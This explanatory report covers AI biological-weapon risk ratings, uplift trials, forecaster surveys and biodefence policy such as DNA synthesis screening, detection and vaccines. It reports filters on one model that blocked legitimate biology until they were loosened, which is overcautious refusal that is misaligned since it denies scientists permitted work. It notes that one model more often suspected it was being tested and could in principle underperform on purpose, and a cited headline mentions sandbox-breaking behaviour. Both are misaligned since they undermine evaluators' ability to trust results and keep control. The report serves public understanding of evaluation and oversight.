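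Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to show that a new model does not cross a threshold. According to a commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff write a report that makes an "affirmative case" for this. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then approve or reject the report.

The change also makes weak studies less useful to developers. A small trial will usually make a model look safe if the company only has to report whether it found significant uplift. If the company has to rule uplift out, the same trial is inconclusive and the stronger safeguards stay in place. A company that wants to avoid costly safeguards then has a reason to pay for better trials.

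Until about 2025, developers could often rule out serious risk easily, because their models scored worse than experts on biology benchmarks. According to METR's account of the Active Site trial, this stopped working once models outscored the experts.

Under this rule, companies only need to rule out an uplift large enough to matter, and a trial can do that. Active Site's result, for example, is hard to reconcile with a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models. If companies had to prove that uplift was exactly zero, every sufficiently knowledgeable model would eventually count as dangerous, because nobody can prove a negative. A sceptic could object that the rule already has this effect, and the objection is stronger when a company has not stated how much uplift would be too much.

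Safeguards can be worth having even when a developer is unsure whether a model is dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous without safeguards, *H* the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the harm would be 100 times the cost, any chance of danger above 1% is enough. But a large enough *H* can justify almost any precaution, so a developer also needs a reason to think that *p* is not negligible.

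Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked so much legitimate biology that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026 (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. A later version, Fable 5.2, had about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor in early testing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust.

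### The evidence behind the 2025 decisions

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic cited its own planning trial with human participants and benchmark results showing that Claude had passed the expert average in virology.

Anthropic also mentioned a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, in which it saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, including those with only the internet. Anthropic thought this suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people believe. The pilot was far too small to settle this, and most novices in the later Active Site trial failed at harder tasks. Still, it is reasonable in principle to infer that a model that improves beginners' plans is more dangerous if they can do the manual work without help.

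OpenAI and Google had less evidence from human trials to cite, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison listed no recent uplift trial for either company. The Hindustan Times reported that results on the Virology Capabilities Test had influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk and about whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully. It put the subject "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios".

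Anthropic's new filters, which its risk rating required, did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers for the first eleven months after their introduction, from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Known weapons and novel ones

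In 2026 Anthropic began rating models separately for two dangers. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which normally require rare expertise.

According to *CB Threat Models*, a private summary of the system card, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, partly because the model could save even experts a lot of time. Its wording then became firmer. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, wording that fits a precaution. In September it wrote of Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities".

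That is a claim about what the model can do, and it is stronger than "cannot rule out". The published evidence for it still comes from written work and expert judgement, since no published laboratory trial appears to have tested a 2026 model with novices. Anthropic may have better evidence that it considers too hazardous to publish.

Anthropic used similarly firm language in an October 2026 filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the company as writing that its best models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons. The statement is weaker evidence than a system card because companies list risks broadly in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

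Anthropic changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change a clarification and said the new wording more closely tracks the danger it is concerned about.

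The new test sounds harder to meet. A few weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding is much closer to the old wording than to the new. It does not prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because Anthropic did not specify whether the uplift applied to novel weapons. Still, the timing raises doubts about Anthropic's description of the change as a clarification.

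Anthropic also handled uncertainty differently in the two cases. In May 2025 it tightened safeguards because it could not confidently rule out the danger. In June 2026 it called its CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than before but still concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold. This may be defensible because Mythos 5 already had strong biological safeguards, so a mistaken rating would do less harm than in 2025. Even so, Anthropic seems to have required less evidence to rule out CB-2 than it had required in 2025.

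### The latest rating and its critics

Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the most recent of these models. Anthropic again decided it did not reach CB-2. The blogger thezvi, who regularly reviews system cards, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The evidence included an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the resulting reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with the less capable Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 thought that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often exaggerated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered.

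These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time on plans that still would not work. But graders and participants estimated the time savings. Nobody measured the savings against a group working without the model, and the participants knew what they were testing.

thezvi's main complaint was that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This is a serious weakness. If a company compares each model mainly with the one before it, a long series of modest increases can take it past a dangerous level without any single release standing out. A stated score would not be a perfect guide either, but outsiders could at least check whether the company had kept to it.

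An outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 also agreed with Anthropic's rating but criticised how the company had reached it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. Anthropic had given the model a million tokens of text, which would cost a customer $50, while people had two to three hours at a researcher's wage of $150 to $250 an hour. On those figures, each person's time cost at least six times as much as the model's text. The reviewers estimated the gap at two to ten times.

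They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of the chemical and biological rating. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the underlying model before the release of Mythos 5.2, but the METR findings that thezvi quotes are about AI research and do not verify the biological rating.

Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model, Help Net Security reported. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that detects a test could in principle deliberately underperform, so a low score would be less reassuring.

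### What forecasters expected

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely an epidemic is, which developers' risk ratings do not estimate.

The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models met several conditions, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If those annual rates held for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

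Too few past cases are on record to test these estimates, but the forecasts in the institute's next study were easier to check. Before Active Site announced its result, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology.

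| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for people with models was 27%, about five times the actual rate. Chance in a small trial does not explain the gap, because with four successes among 77 people, the true success rate could plausibly have been only as high as 13%. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% looks too high. The overall forecast for the internet-only group was better, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

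The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off for both groups. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with only the internet, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their own routine tasks are for a beginner. Despite having laboratory skill themselves, they overlooked its importance, which sceptics often accuse people who worry about AI of doing. However, there were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

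### How their estimates moved

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result and seeing one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

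The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and counted any outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A trial of novices using chatbots provides little evidence about accidents, which may help explain why the median moved so little. The fall was also small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

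Parry and colleagues also asked how different trial results would change the estimated risk of an outbreak. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without them, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate would roughly double to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median prediction for novices with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND researchers reread the participants' notebooks and found that wrong advice from older models had contributed to many of the failures. Parry and colleagues noted that benchmark scores had risen faster than most forecasters expected. Forecasters have therefore underestimated what models know and overestimated what novices can do with them, so it is hard to tell whether their latest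 predictions will prove too high or too low.

### The 2023 forecast, three years on

In July 2023 Dario Amodei warned that within two to three years models might be able to fill in all the missing steps for a biological attack. That September, Anthropic wrote in its policy that the ASL-3 requirements might start to matter "in the next year or two".

Both forecasts were good, judged by the companies' own ratings. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 slightly before Amodei's range began, 20 months after the policy and 22 months after the testimony. OpenAI's High rating came two years after the testimony. In April 2026, well within the range, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for known weapons.

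However, Amodei's company, Anthropic, both made the forecast and gave most of these ratings. Independent evidence from the summer of 2025, when the forecast's range began, is less favourable to it. Nearly all the novices with leading models failed to complete Active Site's core tasks. In 2026, people in Anthropic's own trials were still writing plans with mistakes that would make them fail.

Amodei's forecast was also very hard to prove wrong. He predicted a substantial risk, not a certainty, if safeguards weren't added, and companies then added them. The absence of an attack therefore doesn't refute him. He correctly anticipated when developers would start to worry seriously about their own models, and models now know far more virology than they did in 2023. However, the public evidence does not show that current models can fill in every missing step.

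### Who tests, who pays and who publishes

A small number of people produce most of this evidence. SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science developed some of the biological tests for Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, another private summary of the model's system card. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025.

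The acknowledgements in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest that the field is small. They thank Ella Guest of RAND's planning trial, Kevin Esvelt and Anjali Gopal of the MIT exercises, Joe Torres of Active Site, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, and the institute that ran the forecasts. People who review one another's work this often may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

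But the same list includes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, one of the best-known sceptics. Few people have the expertise to design these tests. The circle also produced and published the Active Site result, which surprised most of the specialists surveyed. Developers had helped pay for that trial through the Frontier Model Forum, but its inconclusive result gave them little evidence that their models were either dangerous or harmless.

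Secrecy is harder to defend in general terms, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company withheld a result because it was hazardous or because it was embarrassing. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions and included a section on their scope. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suggested a workable way to keep hazardous details private, which is to have an independent assessor see all the evidence and publish only its conclusions. SecureBio has described such an arrangement for an earlier risk report, although it also helps build Anthropic's tests.

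In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is better than letting management choose them, but the trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, is still part of Anthropic's structure.

### Accusations of commercial motives

Critics accuse developers of both hiding the danger and exaggerating it. Those who say developers hide it argue that a company loses money when it delays a model. One critic of Anthropic's 2024 policy objected that it left the final decision to a chief executive who is "hugely incentivized" to release models. The reply was that he can only approve or reject a case made by others, which limits his discretion but does not remove the incentive. The financial pressure has since grown. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on the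 eve of its stock market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, though it said it had tested the model for longer than usual.

The opposite accusation is that warnings about catastrophe advertise how powerful a model is and encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In October 2023 Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture". He worked for Meta, which was then releasing open-weight models and had its own commercial reasons to oppose such rules.

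Anthropic's safeguards are some evidence that it was not exaggerating the risk, because they irritated scientists who were paying customers until the company loosened them. This evidence is not conclusive, since a company might accept annoying customers in exchange for favourable regulation. A company's motives don't show whether its risk rating is correct, but they are a good reason to want outside trials and thresholds with published numbers.

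### Who changed position

The developers changed their position most. OpenAI went from finding "at most a mild uplift" in January 2024 to treating a model as High 18 months later. Anthropic judged in 2023 that the effect of its models was probably small, could not rule out a serious effect in 2025, and said in 2026 that its models had a dangerous capability. Stronger models explain much of this change, so neither company had to conclude that its earlier view was wrong.

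RAND published both a trial that found no significant uplift and a paper arguing that models already increase the risk. Different researchers wrote them, so the two publications are not evidence that one group changed its mind.

Some people who had been more worried became less so. According to METR's account, the Active Site result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Torres told the Hindustan Times that the result should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Ouagrham-Gormley stressed the practical barriers to biological weapons in 2012 and was still doing so in 2026.

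## Biodefence as the response

Safeguards inside models are not enough to prevent an attack. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, reported in 2026 that removing the safeguards from such models is cheap and easy. Closed models are not tamper-proof either, and Guerra assumes that someone will find a way around any single protection.

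Other defences therefore have to work even after a model has given someone a dangerous answer. Biodefence, much of which predates language models, consists of measures to prevent, detect, withstand and trace biological attacks.

### RAND's layered strategy

In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy for preventing attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra, its lead author, does not find that scale hard to imagine, because a natural pandemic has already reached it. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, compared with about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19.

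The strategy has nine measures, which serve four aims:

- Limit information, with stronger safeguards in models and managed access to sensitive tools.
- Limit materials, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.
- Detect misuse early, through real-time monitoring.
- Respond quickly and work out who was responsible, which may also deter people from trying.

RAND wants several layers of defence because different attackers will get past different ones. Guerra thinks that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow down a state with a biological weapons programme, and that early detection and attribution might deter such a state.

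In a hypothetical case where four independent layers each stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 would get through. A state that has its own experts and makes its own DNA would avoid the first two layers, so one in four of its attempts would get through. Sophisticated attacks are too rare to measure the real percentages, so the case for layers depends more on this kind of reasoning than on data.

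Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

### How suppliers screen an order

Biologists often order DNA online from a supplier that builds it from the sequence they send. Some laboratories instead own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site. Either way, someone who has learned what to make still needs the physical material, and synthesis screening is meant to keep it from people who would misuse it.

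Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, outlines the usual process (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). With the record-keeping that US guidance recommends, it has four steps:

1. Check the order. Software compares it with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. Check the customer. The supplier confirms who the buyer is and where they work.
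3. Review any match. Staff look into the intended use, then decide whether to make the order.
4. Keep records, so that investigators can later find out who received what.

The third step is necessary because a match is often harmless. Related organisms share many genes, so a harmless microbe can have stretches in common with a dangerous one. A harmless order will almost never match a dangerous sequence by chance, since a sequence of 50 letters can take about 10³⁰ forms (4⁵⁰). The American rules of 2024 allowed for harmless matches by letting suppliers exempt sequences that formally counted as a concern but posed no known risk, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

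ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends verifying everyone who receives a sequence of concern, from the first buyer to the end user, and recording each transfer.

### Where screening falls short

Gammack calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system". Many suppliers belong to an industry group with a common screening protocol, but a company that skips the checks saves money and may win the order. Screening also delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away.

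Most of the software checks for resemblance to known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps a dangerous function. Each supplier also sees only its own orders, so it may not recognise a project that a customer has split among several companies.

Different tools can classify the same sequence differently. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, found that in most such cases, only one tool differed from the rest. They traced the differences to the tools' methods or to what the toolmakers counted as a sequence of concern. This is fairly encouraging, because governments can settle a disagreement about definitions more easily than they can predict the function of a new sequence.

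*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes another possible improvement, checking a design's audit logs before anyone makes the DNA. This could help a supplier judge an unfamiliar sequence from a cooperative customer, but it would do little against someone who designed the sequence privately with open software.

### American rules from 2023 to November 2026

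Screening in the United States began as a voluntary effort after scientists assembled a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, with private groups developing software for suppliers to use. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the policies that followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for firmer screening of nucleic acid synthesis. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which would require anyone spending federal life sciences research money to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening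 Policies in the US* says parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025.

Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered federal agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The order still called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, which the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of scientists, companies and officials, strongly supported (EBRC (2025)). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also included screening (ARI (2026)).

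The replacement for the existing DNA screening standard was 15 months late, and suppliers spent that time preparing for rules that might soon no longer apply. On 13 October 2026, the existing standard was due to switch from screening sequences by what they resembled to screening them by what they could do. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised.

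The White House published the new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Buyers using federal life sciences research funds | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
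| Proof that a supplier complies | Mostly the supplier's own word | Certification, and screening software verified by a federal agency |
| Length of sequence checked | Stretches of 200 letters, with a change due in October 2026 | Orders of 50 letters or more |
| Benchtop machines | Controls on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Verified screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

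The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the software. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run adversarial tests on suppliers. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A funding recipient that breaks the rules can lose its money immediately and become ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

### What biosecurity experts made of the new policy

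*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports three American specialists' views on new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford regarded the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt also welcomed the rules and expected them to make misuse harder, but he found some important wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one tool among many.

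王 describes the earlier system as voluntary, which is only partly right, because the 2024 framework already required recipients of federal funding to buy from compliant suppliers. The larger change is that someone other than the supplier will now check the supplier's compliance.

However, the policy covers federally funded researchers, who are among the people least likely to be planning an attack. NTI points out that the rules don't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and that suppliers don't have to screen orders from them. Esvelt hopes suppliers will apply the same checks to every customer anyway. Some probably will, since running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

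Gronvall also noted that the policy applies only within the United States and only to new benchtop machines, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The policy encourages trade-in schemes for older machines but does not require them. Endy worried that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time, and that its duties depend on funding Congress may not provide.

Only Congress can extend the rules to everyone. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Gammack's company would prefer a national law over separate state rules,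 such as the one proposed in California.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry has to operate, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. Those manufacturers may also gain, because a legal requirement would remove the price advantage of competitors that skip screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, where an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, among the risks lawmakers need to manage. This risk is a reason to examine the details of a bill, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking every order.

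### Britain and the European Union

Britain still relied on guidance in mid-2026. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, says that officials had surveyed suppliers and users about how widely they followed the guidance, and planned to decide within a year whether to make it law. Keir Starmer's government, which made that plan, has since left office, so its successor could change it.

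The European Commission has included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI. A law could cover private buyers, whom the American policy leaves out. Until it passes, the EU is behind the United States in setting enforceable rules. British and EU officials have met to compare their approaches.

American rules may affect suppliers in other countries before those countries pass their own laws. Hopkins argues that conditions for selling into the US market could spread screening through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. A European supplier that wants orders from American universities would have to meet the American standard. The standard would not affect a supplier that sells only in its own country.

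### Finding an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past these controls, the next task is to detect the outbreak. An ordinary laboratory test checks for a pathogen that a doctor already suspects. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, and software sorts it by organism. This can reveal an infection that nobody thought to test for, including an engineered one.

British hospitals now use the method on patients with severe respiratory illness. The UK government reports that diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Eighteen hospital sites were taking part by July 2026, although the government had aimed for as many as 30 hospital trusts.

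A related programme collects sequencing data from eight large hospital sites to follow national trends. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples. This is good evidence that the system works on sick patients in winter, but weaker evidence of how soon it would detect something new, which depends on whether early patients happen to reach a participating hospital.

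Suppose 5% of severe cases go to a hospital that sequences patient samples. The chance that at least one of the first *n* severe cases is sequenced is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 cases and reaches 90% at about 45. By then many more people would have mild infections. Having more hospitals sequence samples would shorten the delay more than a faster test would.

Wastewater can reveal infections in people who never see a doctor. Britain has built a system for collecting and analysing wastewater at 31 sites, but so far the system has supported targeted tests for 12 priority pathogens, and these tests would probably miss a new pathogen.

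In the United States, a 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concluded that most of the technologies for a strong defence already exist but nobody has joined them into one system (CGSR (2026)). The British figures fit that description, since sequencing works well where hospitals have it but coverage is limited.

### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Masks and clean indoor air can help from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone has identified the pathogen. A well-fitting respirator filters most of the particles a person would otherwise breathe in. Ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or disable particles in a whole room, so they also protect people who forget or refuse to wear a mask.

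The Wells–Riley equation, a standard model of airborne infection, shows roughly how much this can achieve. In a simple form, the chance that a person becomes infected in a shared room is

P = 1 − e^(−D ÷ Q),

where D combines how much infectious material people breathe out with how long the person stays and how fast they breathe, and Q is the flow of clean air. If the chance of infection is 40%, doubling the clean air lowers it to about 23%. Doubling it again gives about 12%. The equation assumes that the air in the room mixes evenly, so it understates the risk to someone sitting next to an infected person.

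These measures are simple but slow to install. A government can store masks in a warehouse, but cleaning indoor air requires changing ventilation or fitting equipment in thousands of schools, hospitals and offices before an outbreak begins. In 2026, Britain planned to replenish its stocks of protective equipment and improve its arrangements for distributing them.

Research money for this layer looks small. A British competition offered up to £2 million for detection, AI-assisted medical products and "non-pharmaceutical protective systems", according to Digital Watch's *UK Defence Innovation opens Biosecurity Frontiers competition with up to £2 million*. The organisers expected to fund five to seven projects across all three areas. UK Defence Innovation's *Biosecurity Frontiers* (2026) shows that they later received so many proposals that they needed extra time to assess them, so there seems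 to be no shortage of ideas.

### Vaccines and drugs within 100 days

Several governments have adopted the 100 Days Mission, the goal of having vaccines and treatments ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. Britain has opened a Moderna factory that can make mRNA vaccines at scale. Britain also spends £606 million a year on health research that it counts towards the mission.

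Even 100 days is a long time to wait for a vaccine if nothing else is slowing the outbreak. The table's assumptions are that 100 people are infected when work on the vaccine begins and that cases then double at a steady rate.

| Cases double every | Doublings in 100 days | Infections by day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | About 105 million |
| 10 days | 10 | About 102,000 |
| 20 days | 5 | 3,200 |

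Real outbreaks slow as people change their behaviour or become immune, so the first row is too pessimistic. But it shows why a fast vaccine is not enough by itself, and why masks, clean air and isolation have to slow the spread while scientists develop one. Early detection also helps. In the fastest case, starting work on the vaccine ten days sooner would leave a quarter as many people infected by the time it was ready.

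AI may shorten part of the wait for a vaccine. The UK government credits a Cambridge team with the first entirely AI-designed vaccine, which is meant to protect against whole families of viruses. But researchers still have to test a vaccine in people, whose immune systems take weeks to respond, and factories have to make the doses. Faster design helps most when governments have already arranged the trials and paid for spare factory capacity.

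### Tracing an attack

Attribution means working out who caused an outbreak. Investigators compare the pathogen's genome with known strains and look for signs of engineering, then combine the results with police work and intelligence. *Invisible Challenges, Visible Action* (Weller and Clark, 2025) describes the Microbial Forensics Consortium that Britain is setting up for this purpose. Britain has also held its first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering.

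Governments can already attribute some poisonings. Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands analysed samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and concluded that Russia had poisoned him with a rare toxin. But that case involved one victim with powerful enemies. It would be much harder to trace a virus to those responsible if it had spread through several countries before anyone noticed it.

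The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, thinks attribution has improved since the 2001 letter attacks, but "we are still not fully ready" to identify who is responsible for the next attack, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The commission warns that AI could help design agents that escape existing methods, but also expects AI to help investigators.

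Attribution deters some attackers more than others. A government that expects retaliation may hold back, and participants in the Livermore workshop thought covert use likely enough that detection and attribution should be central to US strategy. Someone who expects to die in the attack has less to fear from being identified, but good preparation might still deter that person by making mass casualties less likely. RAND therefore treats preparedness as a form of deterrence, and Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* bases a whole strategy on the same idea.

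### AI for defence and vetted access

The same abilities that worry AI developers are useful for defence. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI a priority for biodefence technology, calling for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures (*AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, 2026). British health officials already use AI tools to predict which bird flu strains might infect people.

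The Hindustan Times compares the companies' different approaches. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, in April 2026. A month later, the company started a programme that sponsors vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and gives government partners access. Google DeepMind is working with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, on prevention, detection and response. In September, Anthropic began giving vetted professionals access to more of its models' biology abilities.

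There is still little evidence that these programmes improve biodefence. The Hindustan Times writes that OpenAI's approach "is delivering results", but its example is an analysis of mouse brain cells for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which does not show that anyone could detect or stop an outbreak sooner.

Google DeepMind has demonstrated SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden watermark in the design of a protein. The watermark could help suppliers and investigators identify designs made with participating tools, but an attacker would presumably use a tool that doesn't add one.

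Vetted access is meant as a middle course between blocking everyone and trusting everyone. Guerra wants managed access instead of blanket bans, and points to existing systems that let approved researchers use human genome data closed to the public. She told Axios that the data most easily misused should also have tiers of access. Companies already keep much of their biological data private, so she is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities.

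The hard part of vetting is deciding who is legitimate. A university post is easy to verify, but it doesn't prove good intentions, and the people in Anthropic's published biology cases were working scientists. Strict checks could also shut out students, small companies and researchers in poorer countries without a well-known institution to vouch for them. Vetting is probably better at keeping out amateurs than at stopping a trained scientist working for a weapons programme.

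### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures come from *Great Britain* in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, which appears to reprint the government's own text.

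The £200 million consists of credits and services rather than cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits are useful if the lab needs a lot of computing, but they cannot pay for laboratory staff or sequencing machines, and they usually cost a company less than their list price to supply. It would therefore be misleading to add the sums together and describe a £300 million lab.

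WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) confirms the public share of £100 million and reports that it is part of a £165 million national initiative. The other £65 million is for surveillance and medical products against priority pathogens. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gives the same numbers but mistakenly uses euros instead of pounds.

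Press accounts also differ about the lab's purpose. The Hindustan Times gives it two objectives, one of which is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government's text instead emphasises earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, which the lab will start with. The separate AI Security Institute already tests models for dangerous abilities.

Keeping the two bodies separate is sensible, because a lab that depends on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily judge whether those companies' models are safe. There are no results to assess yet. The lab's usefulness will depend largely on whether hospitals and public health agencies adopt what it develops, since detection is currently weakest in its coverage.

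### What biodefence costs researchers

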